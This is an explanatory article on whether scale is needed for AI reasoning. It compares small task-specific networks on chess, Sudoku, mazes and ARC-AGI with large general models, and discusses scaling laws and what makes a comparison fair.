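# Is scale necessary for gains in AI reasoning? Small task-specific models compared with large general ones

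## What counts as scale, and what makes a comparison between models fair

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks, which calculate their output using adjustable numbers called parameters that are set during training. Over the past decade, companies have made these networks larger, trained them on more text and used more computing power to do so. Researchers call this scaling, and as it has continued, the networks have become better at nearly everything, including mathematics, programming and other work that needs reasoning. Scaling has produced large general models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which are trained on broad data and meant for any task. A task-specific model is trained for a single kind of problem and can be thousands of times smaller. Since 2024, several small task-specific models have outscored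 general ones on puzzles, geometry and formal proof, though general models later overtook some of them. People draw very different conclusions from these results, partly because they define scale differently and partly because many of the comparisons were uneven.

### The example of chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a machine built only for chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. Since then chess programs have become stronger while needing less hardware. Stockfish, a free engine that searches ahead through possible continuations, has run on home computers since 2008 and now plays far above any human. Its main rival, the open-source Leela Chess Zero, uses a neural network to help choose moves. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, using networks of a new design, beat Stockfish in several online tournaments. The version tested in the paper has 191 million parameters. Kimi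 K3, a large general model, has 2.5 trillion, about 13,000 times as many.

Early versions of ChatGPT broke the rules of chess within a few moves. An article that O'Reilly republished explains that nearly all of such a model's parameters and training went into abilities that are useless in chess. The independent researcher Maxim Saplin tested the chatbots of about 2024 against a program that picked legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games and could ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but none won a game. By comparison, a random player with the white pieces beats another random player about one time in ten. By December 2025, *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had ranked more than 50 models on a similar test, and the best played well enough to be rated against a chess engine.

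Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) report the most recent ratings in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They built Queen, a chess model with about 4 billion parameters. They had Queen and several other models play 32 games each against eight engines of known strength, and converted the results to the rating scale of the chess site Lichess.

| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
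|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |
| C1-4B, an earlier small chess model | 514 |

On such a rating scale, a player who is d points stronger expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. Queen leads Gemini-3.1-Pro by 496 points, so it should score about 95 points in 100 games. General models now play chess at a respectable club level, but a system that Bhaskar and colleagues put at a thousandth of their size still beats them easily. Whether this is evidence against the need for scale depends on which kind of scale is meant and on what the small system contained.

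### Four things that go by the name of scale

The most common measure of scale is the number of parameters, but it isn't simple to apply, because many large models consist of sub-networks and run only a few at a time. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion of its 2.5 trillion parameters for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The count also doesn't measure how well the parameters are arranged. When Leela's developers replaced a 195-million-parameter network with the 191-million-parameter one, which had a different design, the engine gained more than 100 rating points.

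Training data is the material a model learns from. The amount is usually counted in tokens, but for a chess network the natural unit is the board position.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations spent on training, measured in FLOP. For standard language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2; working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, which makes 4. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

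Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer. It comes to about 2 operations per parameter per token, and it grows with long reasoning, repeated attempts and search, so even a small model can use a lot of it. The Leela network inside Queen has 240 million parameters and represents the board as 64 tokens, one per square, so evaluating a position once takes about 3 × 10^10 operations. An engine that used it to evaluate 10,000 positions before each move would need 3 × 10^14. Kimi K3 uses about 2 × 10^15 to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, only seven times as much, although the model is ten thousand times bigger.

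### What the Chinchilla law predicts, and what it leaves open

The case for scaling rests in good part on scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's average error from its size, its data or its training compute. The best known comes from the Chinchilla project. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results with

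L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

L is the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text, measured as the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. E is the part no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from having a finite number of parameters, and multiplying that number by ten divides this error by about 2.2. B/D^β is the extra error from training on a finite amount of text, and multiplying that amount by ten divides this error by about 1.9.

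Which of two models is larger can depend on how scale is measured. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but used slightly less training compute, because it was trained on much less text.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
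| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The smaller model should have the lower error, and in DeepMind's tests it did outperform the larger one. The formula's constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to data read off the original paper's figures, the curve kept its shape, but the constants changed to E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

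None of this determines how large a model needs to be for a single task. L is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide large changes in one skill, such as chess. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a chess game, and a model's error on those tokens falls from 2 to 1. The average falls by only 0.0001. By the formula, shrinking Chinchilla to a tenth of its size while keeping its data raises the average by 0.10, a thousand times as much. The constants were also fitted to one mixture of text and one family of networks. A network trained only on chess positions has its own curve, which may flatten out at a far smaller size.

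Error per token also differs from success at a task. A model that needs 50 correct steps to solve a problem will succeed 61% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 95% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. A small improvement in average error can therefore greatly raise the success rate, which is a point in favour of scale. But the formula has no term for inference compute, search, or a program that catches wrong steps, which are other ways to get the same gain.

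### When a narrow problem is well formulated

Much depends on how the problem is formulated, which includes what the model sees, what it must output, and how someone checks the answer. A narrow problem is well formulated if it has four properties, and chess moves have all of them.

The first is a fixed form of input and output. A chess position always fits on 64 squares, and the answer is always one move. General models have to recover that form from text, and their performance can depend on how the text presents it. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT-3.5 could hardly get through a game without illegal moves when people just told it their moves in chat, but played legally and passably for about 30 moves when each message repeated the full record of the game.

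Next is the verifier, a program that reliably decides whether a proposed answer is correct. In chess, a few lines of code can check whether a move is legal. Judging whether the move is good is harder, but the chess engine Stockfish, with enough time, is so much stronger than the models under test that researchers treat its evaluation as correct.

Examples must also be easy to produce in large numbers. Lichess publishes its users' games, and an engine can label any position in them. Stockfish annotated 10 million of these games with about 15 billion move values, too many for people to write by hand. A network of 270 million parameters trained on this data reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess without searching ahead.

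Finally, the test problems must resemble the training ones. C1-4B, the model at the bottom of the ratings above, learned from isolated chess problems and did poorly in whole games. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a rival chess model, reports that C1-4B drew 12 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and won none.

Queen also shows what happens when a property is missing. It writes explanations of its moves, and no program can check whether an explanation is sound. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, against 82.5% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 81.9% for GPT-5.6-Sol. For the chess concepts in its explanations, Queen scored 2.76 out of 5, against 3.30 for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-5.6-Sol was the judge and also scored its own explanations, so the exact scores deserve little trust. But Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, and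 suspect that invented ideas survive from one round of training to the next because nothing filters them out.

Queen's training illustrates the methods that small models rely on. Synthetic data is training examples made by a program or another model rather than collected from people. For Queen, a script generated questions, such as which pieces can give check, along with the answers. Data augmentation turns one example into many through changes that keep the answer valid. In chess, one can swap the colours and flip the board, and the best move flips with it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. The Princeton team adapted Queen's language half from SmolLM3-3B, an ordinary small model with little or no chess training. Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. To start Queen off, the team paid OpenAI $652.35 to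 have GPT-5.6-Sol explain 15,000 positions, and kept the 8,602 explanations whose moves Stockfish accepted.

Pass@k measures the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. The pass@10 figure is useful in practice only if a verifier is available to pick out the correct attempt.

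### Three claims that people run together

One fair test at one date is enough to show that a small model can win on a single task. In chess, this has been beyond dispute for decades.

The claim that scale is unnecessary for the task is stronger, because it covers everything that went into the small model. Queen has few parameters, but it started from the outputs of a much larger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. When the team replaced that model's explanations with templated ones derived from Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation rules, Queen was stronger at each of the four stages they compared (2497 against 2346 at the last). But the team still relied on Leela's network and Stockfish's verdicts, which took years of computing by other people. The claim should therefore specify the kind of scale, since a strong chess player does not need many parameters but may need a great many examples. More parameters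 could still be useful, as a larger network with the same training might play even better.

The third claim is that scale is unnecessary for progress in reasoning generally. Wins on well-formulated problems cannot establish this, however many there are, because the open question is what happens where nobody has a verifier or a stock of examples. A chess engine cannot play draughts, and networks of a few million parameters that solve hard Sudokus likewise do not show that scale is unnecessary for other kinds of reasoning. Conversely, Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods which exploit growing computation win in the long run, but that does not settle which model is best at Sudoku now.

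### Checks for a fair comparison

Even the modest first claim requires a comparison in which the reader knows every way the models differ. Five checks cover most of the ways such a comparison can go wrong.

1. Same test set. Ratings from different pools do not compare. *CHSM8* puts Queen at 2354 over 200 games, not 2697, and C1-4B at about 1110, not 514, and the two papers may not be using the same scale. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, rate Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325, but on a scale that sets the weakest of their models to zero. Size of the test matters too. By the usual arithmetic, 32 games against equal opponents leave a margin of roughly 120 points either way. Queen's lead over Gemini-3.1-Pro is too large for that to explain, whereas Gemini's own lead over GPT-5.6-Sol is not. The team would have liked more games, but a single one with GPT-5.6-Sol often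 cost over $15.

2. Same number of attempts, and the same allowance for thinking. In Game Arena a model that proposes four illegal moves in a row loses the game. In the CHSM8 matches 6–11% of Queen's answers were missing or illegal, and the testers had the model choose again from the legal moves only. Had one such answer cost the game, a player failing on 6% of its moves would have got through 40 moves about one time in twelve. A cut-off can hurt a general model in the same way. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 positions with one best move each, at first gave no credit when a model ran out of tokens before answering, and an outside audit found that several versions of Claude often did. Since October 2026 the test has asked such models to continue, or to give their best move at once.

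3. Same access to tools. The general models that Queen beat had no chess engine, and Queen has one built in. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) makes much of this, and rightly, though its claim that removing the engine costs 2,183 points goes too far: the team ran that test just after the first stage of training, when the full model stood at 1782. The objection holds all the same. A general model with permission to run programs could call Stockfish, and there would be no contest left. The software around a model matters even without an engine. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzles, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model 62.7% with the benchmark's standard set-up, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives it 99.9%. A gap that wide for one model has to come from the conditions of the test.

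4. Same training on the task. In each of seven rounds Queen learned from at least 150,000 explanations that had passed a check by Stockfish; the general models came to the board as their companies sell them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ChessArena*, fine-tuned an open model of 8 billion parameters on chess and brought it close to much larger reasoning models. This is good evidence that training on the task can make up for size. It leaves open what the same training would have done for the larger models, and only that comparison would isolate the effect of size.

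5. Current opponents. When Epoch AI published its puzzles in December 2025, the best general model solved fewer than 40% of them. About two years separate the chatbots that could not beat random moves from a Gemini rated above 2200. Queen's opponents were GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro, and by the time the paper appeared in October 2026 OpenAI had already announced GPT-6 Astra, which the team did not test. Queen's lead of about 500 points is a lead over the general models of some months earlier, and it may well be smaller now.

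## Sudoku and mazes: networks of 5 to 27 million parameters

Much of the recent argument that reasoning does not need scale is based on two small networks. In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. Four months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 5 million parameters for Sudoku and 7 million for mazes. Both learned to solve very hard Sudokus from 1,000 examples. The general models in the same results table, including DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion parameters, scored 0% on these puzzles.

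Other groups have retrained the small networks and mostly reproduced their scores. The large models' scores of zero have not held up well, and there are reasons to doubt that they ever measured what readers thought they did.

### The two test sets

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, assembled both tests. For Sudoku-Extreme they pooled about 4.25 million puzzles, nearly three quarters of them from collections that enthusiasts regard as exceptionally hard. They measured difficulty by counting how often tdoku, a conventional Sudoku program, had to guess and backtrack. The average was 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent benchmark of handmade Sudokus. The networks train on only 1,000 puzzles and are tested on 422,786, a tenth of the pool. No test puzzle is a disguised copy of a training puzzle, and an answer counts only if all 81 cells are right.

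Maze-Hard consists of 1,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, each 30 by 30 cells. The network must mark the shortest route from start to goal. Wang and colleagues kept only mazes where that route is longer than 110 steps.

A thousand examples is very few for a neural network, so training relies heavily on data augmentation. Swapping the digits of a Sudoku for one another preserves its logic, and this alone can turn one puzzle into 362,880. Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 shuffled copies of each training puzzle, so the network trained on a million grids derived from only a thousand independent puzzles.

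### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

An ordinary network passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Wang and colleagues ran the same layers repeatedly to get more steps of computation without adding parameters.

Their model has two parts, each a four-layer transformer (the type of network behind chatbots). Each part has a working memory, called its state, which holds a list of numbers for every cell of the puzzle. The low-level part updates its state twice while the high-level state stays fixed. The high-level part then updates its own state once, using the new low-level state. After two of these cycles, the model computes an answer from the high-level state.

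Training compares that answer with the solution and adjusts the parameters. The model then tries again from the state it has just reached, up to 16 times for each puzzle. Correcting the network after every attempt is called deep supervision. Each correction reaches back only through the last updates, which keeps memory use low even though the whole run is equivalent to a network of 384 layers. A further output estimates whether to stop and move on to another puzzle.

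The result was 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% on Maze-Hard. The paper's abstract claims nearly perfect performance from 1,000 examples, but the near-perfect Sudoku result comes from a separate experiment that used all 3.8 million training puzzles.

Wang and colleagues modelled the two parts on slow and fast regions of the brain and compared them with recordings from mouse cortex. But the hierarchy does not seem to explain the model's success. Leo Raphael Rodrigues and Jian Kang, in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), trained a looping network of the same size without the two levels. At its best point in training, it solved 51.4% of 500 Sudokus, close to the hierarchical model's 55.0%.

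### The Tiny Recursive Model, step by step

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the loop in plainer terms, without the biology. The loop has a question x, a current answer y, and a latent state z that works like rough notes. A single two-layer network updates both y and z.

```
y, z = starting values
repeat up to 16 times:             # supervised improvement steps
    repeat 3 times:                # rounds
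        repeat 6 times:
            z = net(x + y + z)     # rework the notes
        y = net(y + z)             # revise the answer
    guess = output_head(y)         # one digit for each cell
    # in training only:
    compare guess with the solution, adjust the parameters
    if halt_head(y) > 0: stop      # the grid looks correct
```

The network's input includes the question x only when it is updating z, which distinguishes that task from updating y. Each round takes seven calls of the network, and each improvement step takes 21. All 16 steps take 336 calls, or 672 layers of computation at two layers per call. In each improvement step, the first two rounds update y and z without backpropagation, and the error is then backpropagated through the whole third round.

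Suppose an empty cell has 1, 2 and 5 in its row, 3 and 8 in its column, and 4 and 9 elsewhere in its box, so only 6 and 7 remain. At the start, y contains nothing useful about the cell. The six updates of z add information about the other cells to this cell's notes, which come to favour 6 and 7. The update of y then turns the notes into a provisional answer, say 6 with a probability of 55% and 7 with 45%. In the next round y is part of the input, so the provisional 6 can affect every other cell's notes. If another cell in the same column can only be a 6, the updates of z add this conflict to the notes, and the next update of y changes the first cell's answer to 7.

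If 7 is correct, the cell's error, measured as −ln p as in the scaling law, falls from 0.80 when 7 has a probability of 45% to 0.01 when it has 99%. Training adjusts the parameters to produce that reduction. Nobody programmed the idea of a candidate digit, and the real states are 512 numbers per cell, which may not separate neatly into candidates. But Jolicoeur-Martineau did check that decoding y partway through gives a recognisable Sudoku grid, while decoding z does not.

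The halting signal is trained to predict whether the whole grid is currently correct. It saves a lot of training time because the network moves on from a puzzle once it has solved it. (The older model, which had a similar signal, averaged fewer than two steps per Sudoku.) During testing, the network always runs all 16 steps.

Training the network on Sudoku took less than 36 hours on one graphics processor. It scored 87.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, compared with 55.0% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. A version with 7 million parameters scored 85.3% on Maze-Hard, compared with 74.5% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

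### What each part contributed

Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part of the design at a time and trained again.

| Change | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Halting signal of the older model | 86.1% |
| Separate networks for updating z and y | 82.4% |
| No running average of the parameters | 79.9% |
| Four layers instead of two, with half as many updates of z | 79.5% |
| A separate memory for each of the six updates of z | 77.6% |
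| Self-attention between cells | 74.7% |
| Two rounds with two updates of z, instead of three with six | 73.7% |
| One state doing the work of both y and z | 71.9% |
| Corrections that reach back only through the last updates | 56.5% |

The change in the bottom row accounts for most of the gain over the older model. When the new network uses the older model's shortcut for corrections, it scores almost exactly what the older model did.

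Small gaps in this table mean little, because each figure comes from one training run. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, trained the Tiny Recursive Model three times with the official code and got 83.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The difference between 86.1% and 87.4% could easily be luck, but the larger drops are harder to explain that way.

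### Why the smaller network did better

Going from two layers to four doubled the parameters to 10 million and cut accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also halved the number of updates to z, which kept the amount of computation about the same (48 layers per improvement step, compared with 42 for the two-layer network). The extra parameters therefore seem to have caused the drop in accuracy.

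Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the cause is overfitting, but has no theory to support this. With only 1,000 independent puzzles, a larger network can memorise them, and it then does worse on new ones. Later experiments fit this explanation well. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) trained a stripped-down looping network that solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but 55.0% of the test puzzles. They also found that the Tiny Recursive Model's own test accuracy peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end of training, while its training accuracy was still rising.

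Results change with more training data. The Recursive Stem Model, a rival design, never got much above 20% when Glass and colleagues trained it on the 1,000 puzzles, but its developer had reported 97.5% after training it on all 3.8 million and allowing extra loops in the test.

"Less is more" is a finding about scarce data. The Chinchilla formula has no term for memorising a small training set, so in it extra parameters can only lower the error. Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison covers only the small set. Doubling the layers again, this time with all 3.8 million puzzles, would settle whether the finding also holds when data is plentiful.

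### A Sudoku network that cannot do mazes

The version that scored 87.4% on Sudoku scored 0% on mazes. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the failure to some mixture of two causes, both related to how the network passes information between cells. Language models use self-attention, which recalculates for each input which other cells each cell draws on. For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced this with a fixed table of connections, and accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.4%. The first cause is that a fixed table suits Sudoku, where the top-left cell always constrains the same 20 other cells, better than mazes, where the useful connections depend on where the walls are. The second is that the table grows quickly with the size of the grid, from at least 81 × 81 weights for Sudoku to at least 900 × 900 for mazes, and the network grew from 5 million parameters to 19 million.

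Some of the Sudoku score therefore came from a person using knowledge of Sudoku to choose the architecture. This is problem formulation, as described in the previous section, and the parameter count doesn't measure it.

A large maze often has many equally short routes, sometimes millions, but the original scoring accepts only the one stored in the data set. For this reason, Alec Helbling and colleagues made their own single-solution mazes for *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) instead of using Maze-Hard. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Davis, Haller and colleagues kept Maze-Hard but accepted any shortest route. Under that rule, the best Tiny Recursive Model they trained solved 91.9% of the mazes, and the best Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 84.6%.

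Glass and colleagues also found an error in the augmentation code for mazes. The code rotates a maze together with its stored route, but the program that made the data uses a fixed rule to choose between routes of equal length, and rotated routes break that rule. Training on these inconsistent examples cut accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. With the error fixed, the same network reached 94.5%, above the published 85.3%.

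### The zeros of the general models

The 0% scores for DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini come from Wang and colleagues, and Jolicoeur-Martineau copied them. Wang and colleagues say only that they sent the puzzles to the models through the companies' APIs. They don't give the prompt or the number of attempts, and they don't mention letting the models write code, so the models presumably had to work through each grid in text.

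The small networks had trained on a million Sudoku grids, while the general models had no training on the task from the testers. The general models may also have had too few tokens to solve the puzzles. The label "Claude 3.7 8K" suggests a limit of 8,000 tokens, whereas the general models that now solve these Sudokus use between 19,000 and 51,000 tokens per puzzle on average. And if the testers marked the mazes by the stored route, a general model could find a different but equally good path and still score nothing. The small networks could learn from their training examples how the stored routes were chosen, but a general model had no way to infer this.

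Davis and colleagues ran the fairest later test in October 2026. They gave three general models the first 50 puzzles of each set, allowed up to 100,000 tokens and an hour per puzzle, and accepted any shortest route through a maze.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Cost per Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | $1.42 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $1.02 | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | $0.19 | 12% |

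With 50 puzzles the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but GPT-6 Astra has probably overtaken the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's 55.0% on Sudoku without any training by the testers. It remains behind the Tiny Recursive Model. Many of the failures were not errors of reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 of its 50 Sudokus, and the connection to GPT-6 Astra failed on 6. Each model solved about three quarters of its remaining Sudokus. On the mazes, each model returned a malformed grid 16 to 18 times, nearly always with a row of 29 characters instead of 30. The other common maze failure was a reasoning error, in which the route reached the goal but was slightly too long.

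The same team had tested Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and none of them solved any of the 200 puzzles in any set. One set was snowflake Sudoku, a variant with hexagons, and included easy puzzles. Six months later, newer models solved 96–100% of a harder selection. Progress may have been that fast, but a tight output limit or a strict format check would also produce scores of zero. Davis and colleagues state no limits for the April test, so I would not put much weight on its results.

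Davis and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, on 1,000 of the same Sudokus. It solved none of 256 test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. A separate copy, trained and tested on grids with a single blank cell, was right 98.6% of the time, so the training procedure worked. Both copies had to write the 81 digits in order, without writing out any reasoning or revising earlier digits. These results are good evidence that the loop matters more than the training examples, but they don't show how a large model would do if it were trained to reason through Sudokus at length.

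### With and without code

Conventional programs solve these puzzles almost instantly. A Sudoku program that guesses and backtracks will always find the solution, and making 22 guesses takes a computer almost no time. Mazes are even easier, because a standard search spreads outwards from the start and visits each of the 900 cells at most once.

General models can write such programs. Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) advertises a reasoning model that competes with language models on Sudoku. On its demonstration page, the company says it disabled code execution for all the models because public language models would otherwise "cheat" by running a brute-force search in Python. In Joshua8 AI's *Sudoku Night*, a hobbyist's blog post, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote a working solver in 15 seconds, and the solver ran in under a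 tenth of a second. This was one informal trial, not a run over the whole test set, but a correct solver should solve the remaining puzzles too.

Whether general models should be allowed to write code depends on the purpose of the test. If the goal is simply to solve Sudokus, the general model should write a program, and then neither kind of network has an advantage worth paying for. Researchers studying what a network can learn to do internally have good reason to forbid code, but the result is then weak evidence of what general models can do in practice.

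Models also benefit from help that falls short of a full solver. In Justin Waugh's *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which covers many types of logic puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting solved 27.0% when it had to answer directly. It solved 56.0% when it could work in steps and have a program check its moves, though on a smaller selection of puzzles.

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) uses about fifty of these puzzles for a comparison more generous to general models. It counts a puzzle as solved if any of seven general models solved it by any method. Together the seven scored 55.1%, while a looping network of 7 million parameters scored 91.2%. The network had trained on the same five types of puzzle, and the general models date from early 2026 or before, but the comparison otherwise favoured the general models.

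### What the 2026 versions changed

Several groups have since improved the loop. Each started from a different way in which it fails.

| Version | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model (October 2025) | 5 million | 87.4% |
| Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model (May 2026) | 5 million | 98.75%, best of many runs |
| Generative Recursive Reasoning (May 2026) | 10 million | 86.6%; 96.1% with 20 runs |
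| InfiLoop (October 2026) | 7 million | 97.9% |
| Simpler Tiny Recursive Model (November 2026) | 5 million | 92.1%; 96.7% with more loops |

Sghaier and colleagues found that in runs that end in a wrong answer, the network's state settles into a region it cannot leave, however many more steps the network takes. Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu had described the same problem in the older model in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026). The remedy was to add random noise at every improvement step, run many copies in parallel and keep the one with the strongest halting signal. On one puzzle that the network had failed, 8 of 100 noisy runs found the solution. The method raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75% without changing the trained parameters, so the network was already capable of solving most of the puzzles it had been failing.

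Baek and colleagues built the randomness into training. Their network learns how far and in which direction to randomly shift its state at each step, and the final answer is the one most runs agree on. A single run scores 86.6%, compared with the 83.6% they report for the Tiny Recursive Model, and 20 runs score 96.1%. When they gave the Tiny Recursive Model nearly as much computation as the 20 runs, but in one long run, it reached 92.1% and took 15 times as long because its steps must run in sequence.

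Randomness helps most where a problem has several correct answers. One example is completing a chessboard with eight queens so that none attacks another. Baek and colleagues' network solved this task 99.5% of the time in a single run, compared with 66.8% for the Tiny Recursive Model.

InfiLoop, by Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, deals with the opposite trouble, a network that finds the solution and then loses it. In one of their trained copies of the Tiny Recursive Model, about a fifth of the solved Sudokus were wrong again 36 updates later. The original loop throws away the old state and keeps whatever the network has just produced. InfiLoop moves only part of the way:

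new state = old state + γ × (proposal − old state),

where the network sets γ, between 0 and 1, afresh at every update. While the puzzle is unsolved γ stays near 0.40. At the update that completes the grid it jumps to 0.91, so the solution goes into the state almost whole. In Li and colleagues' test no solved puzzle came undone.

The full system scored 97.9% on Sudoku-Extreme and 87.4% on Maze-Hard. The controlled study of longer loops reports a lower Sudoku score, 92.7% after 24,960 layers of computation, so the 97.9% should not be attributed to looping alone. Forgetting also varies between trained networks. A second copy of the Tiny Recursive Model, trained by the original recipe, scored 83.7% at the same depth and improved with the extra loops. For general models, the paper reprints the 0% scores from 2025.

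Glass and colleagues returned to a simpler design, with one state in place of y and z, and one update rule. Some of the numbers in the state change completely at every update, while others are slow averages over dozens of updates, and only these averages produce the answer. With the same parameters and computation as the Tiny Recursive Model, the network peaked at 92.1%, against 88.3%. More important in practice, it still scored 91.2% at the end of training, when the Tiny Recursive Model had fallen to 77.3%. The two performed equally well on mazes. The slow averages appear to help by making memorisation harder, and without them the network's score dropped to the 55.0% mentioned above.

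### Why repeated computation can replace parameters here

Solving a Sudoku means applying a few rules many times, each time to a slightly fuller grid. A looping network reuses the same parameters on each pass, so it learns the rules once, while an ordinary network has separate parameters in every layer and has to learn the rules again for each layer that uses them. If each of the Tiny Recursive Model's 672 layers had its own parameters, it would need about 1.7 billion of them instead of 5 million, and a thousand puzzles would be far too few to train them.

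Experiments support this. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer the same size as their model but without loops. It solved no Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles and 16.9% after training on 3.8 million. Making such a network deeper helped up to a point, but making it wider did not. A still smaller looping network from Davis and colleagues, with 800,000 parameters, crosses off impossible digits and guesses when it gets stuck. It solves 99.99% of the test set. When they cut its 16 internal loops to one, accuracy fell to 48%, and neither four times the training nor the full set of puzzles made up the loss.

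Extra computation also helps after training has finished. Glass and colleagues ran one trained network for different numbers of improvement steps, without changing its parameters. It solved 85.1% of the puzzles with 8 steps, 91.2% with 16, 94.8% with 32 and 96.7% with 64. The total computation is still modest. Davis and colleagues estimate that the Tiny Recursive Model uses about 4 × 10^11 operations on a Sudoku, roughly what Kimi K3, the large general model of the previous section, needs for two tokens.

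These results depend on the puzzles having a few fixed rules. A loop can reuse what is stored in the parameters, but it cannot supply a fact or rule that the network did not learn in training. What these networks learn can also depend on the size of the puzzles they were trained on. Davis and colleagues trained their network on snowflake Sudokus of up to 36 cells and tested it on larger ones. It solved 99.3% of the 42-cell puzzles but only half of the 60-cell puzzles, although the rules were the same. It gave wrong answers to nearly a third of the 60-cell puzzles.

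## ARC-AGI puzzles: an early lead for small models and its reversal

ARC-AGI is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples, whereas a Sudoku network applies one set of rules to every grid. François Chollet designed the benchmark in 2019 to test whether a system can pick up a skill it wasn't prepared for, so success on it would be stronger evidence of reasoning than success at Sudoku. In October 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model, the looping network described in the previous section, outscored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ARC-AGI. Small models had lost that lead by December 2026. The best contest entry then solved about nine in ten puzzles in the harder second version, and one of the leading systems was a general model with 176 billion parameters, made to fit on the contest's modest hardware.

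### An example task, and the three versions

This small task is in the style of the benchmark, with 0 for an empty cell and other digits for colours:

```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
3 0 0     0 0 0       0 4 0     0 0 0       6 0 7     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0       0 0 0  →  0 4 0       0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     3 0 0       0 4 0     0 4 0       6 0 0     ? ? ?
```

The rule seems to be that coloured cells fall until they reach the floor or another coloured cell. If so, the answer has an empty top row, 6 0 0 in the middle and 6 0 7 at the bottom. Turning the grid upside down would also fit the first demonstration, but it would leave the second grid unchanged, and that grid's output is different.

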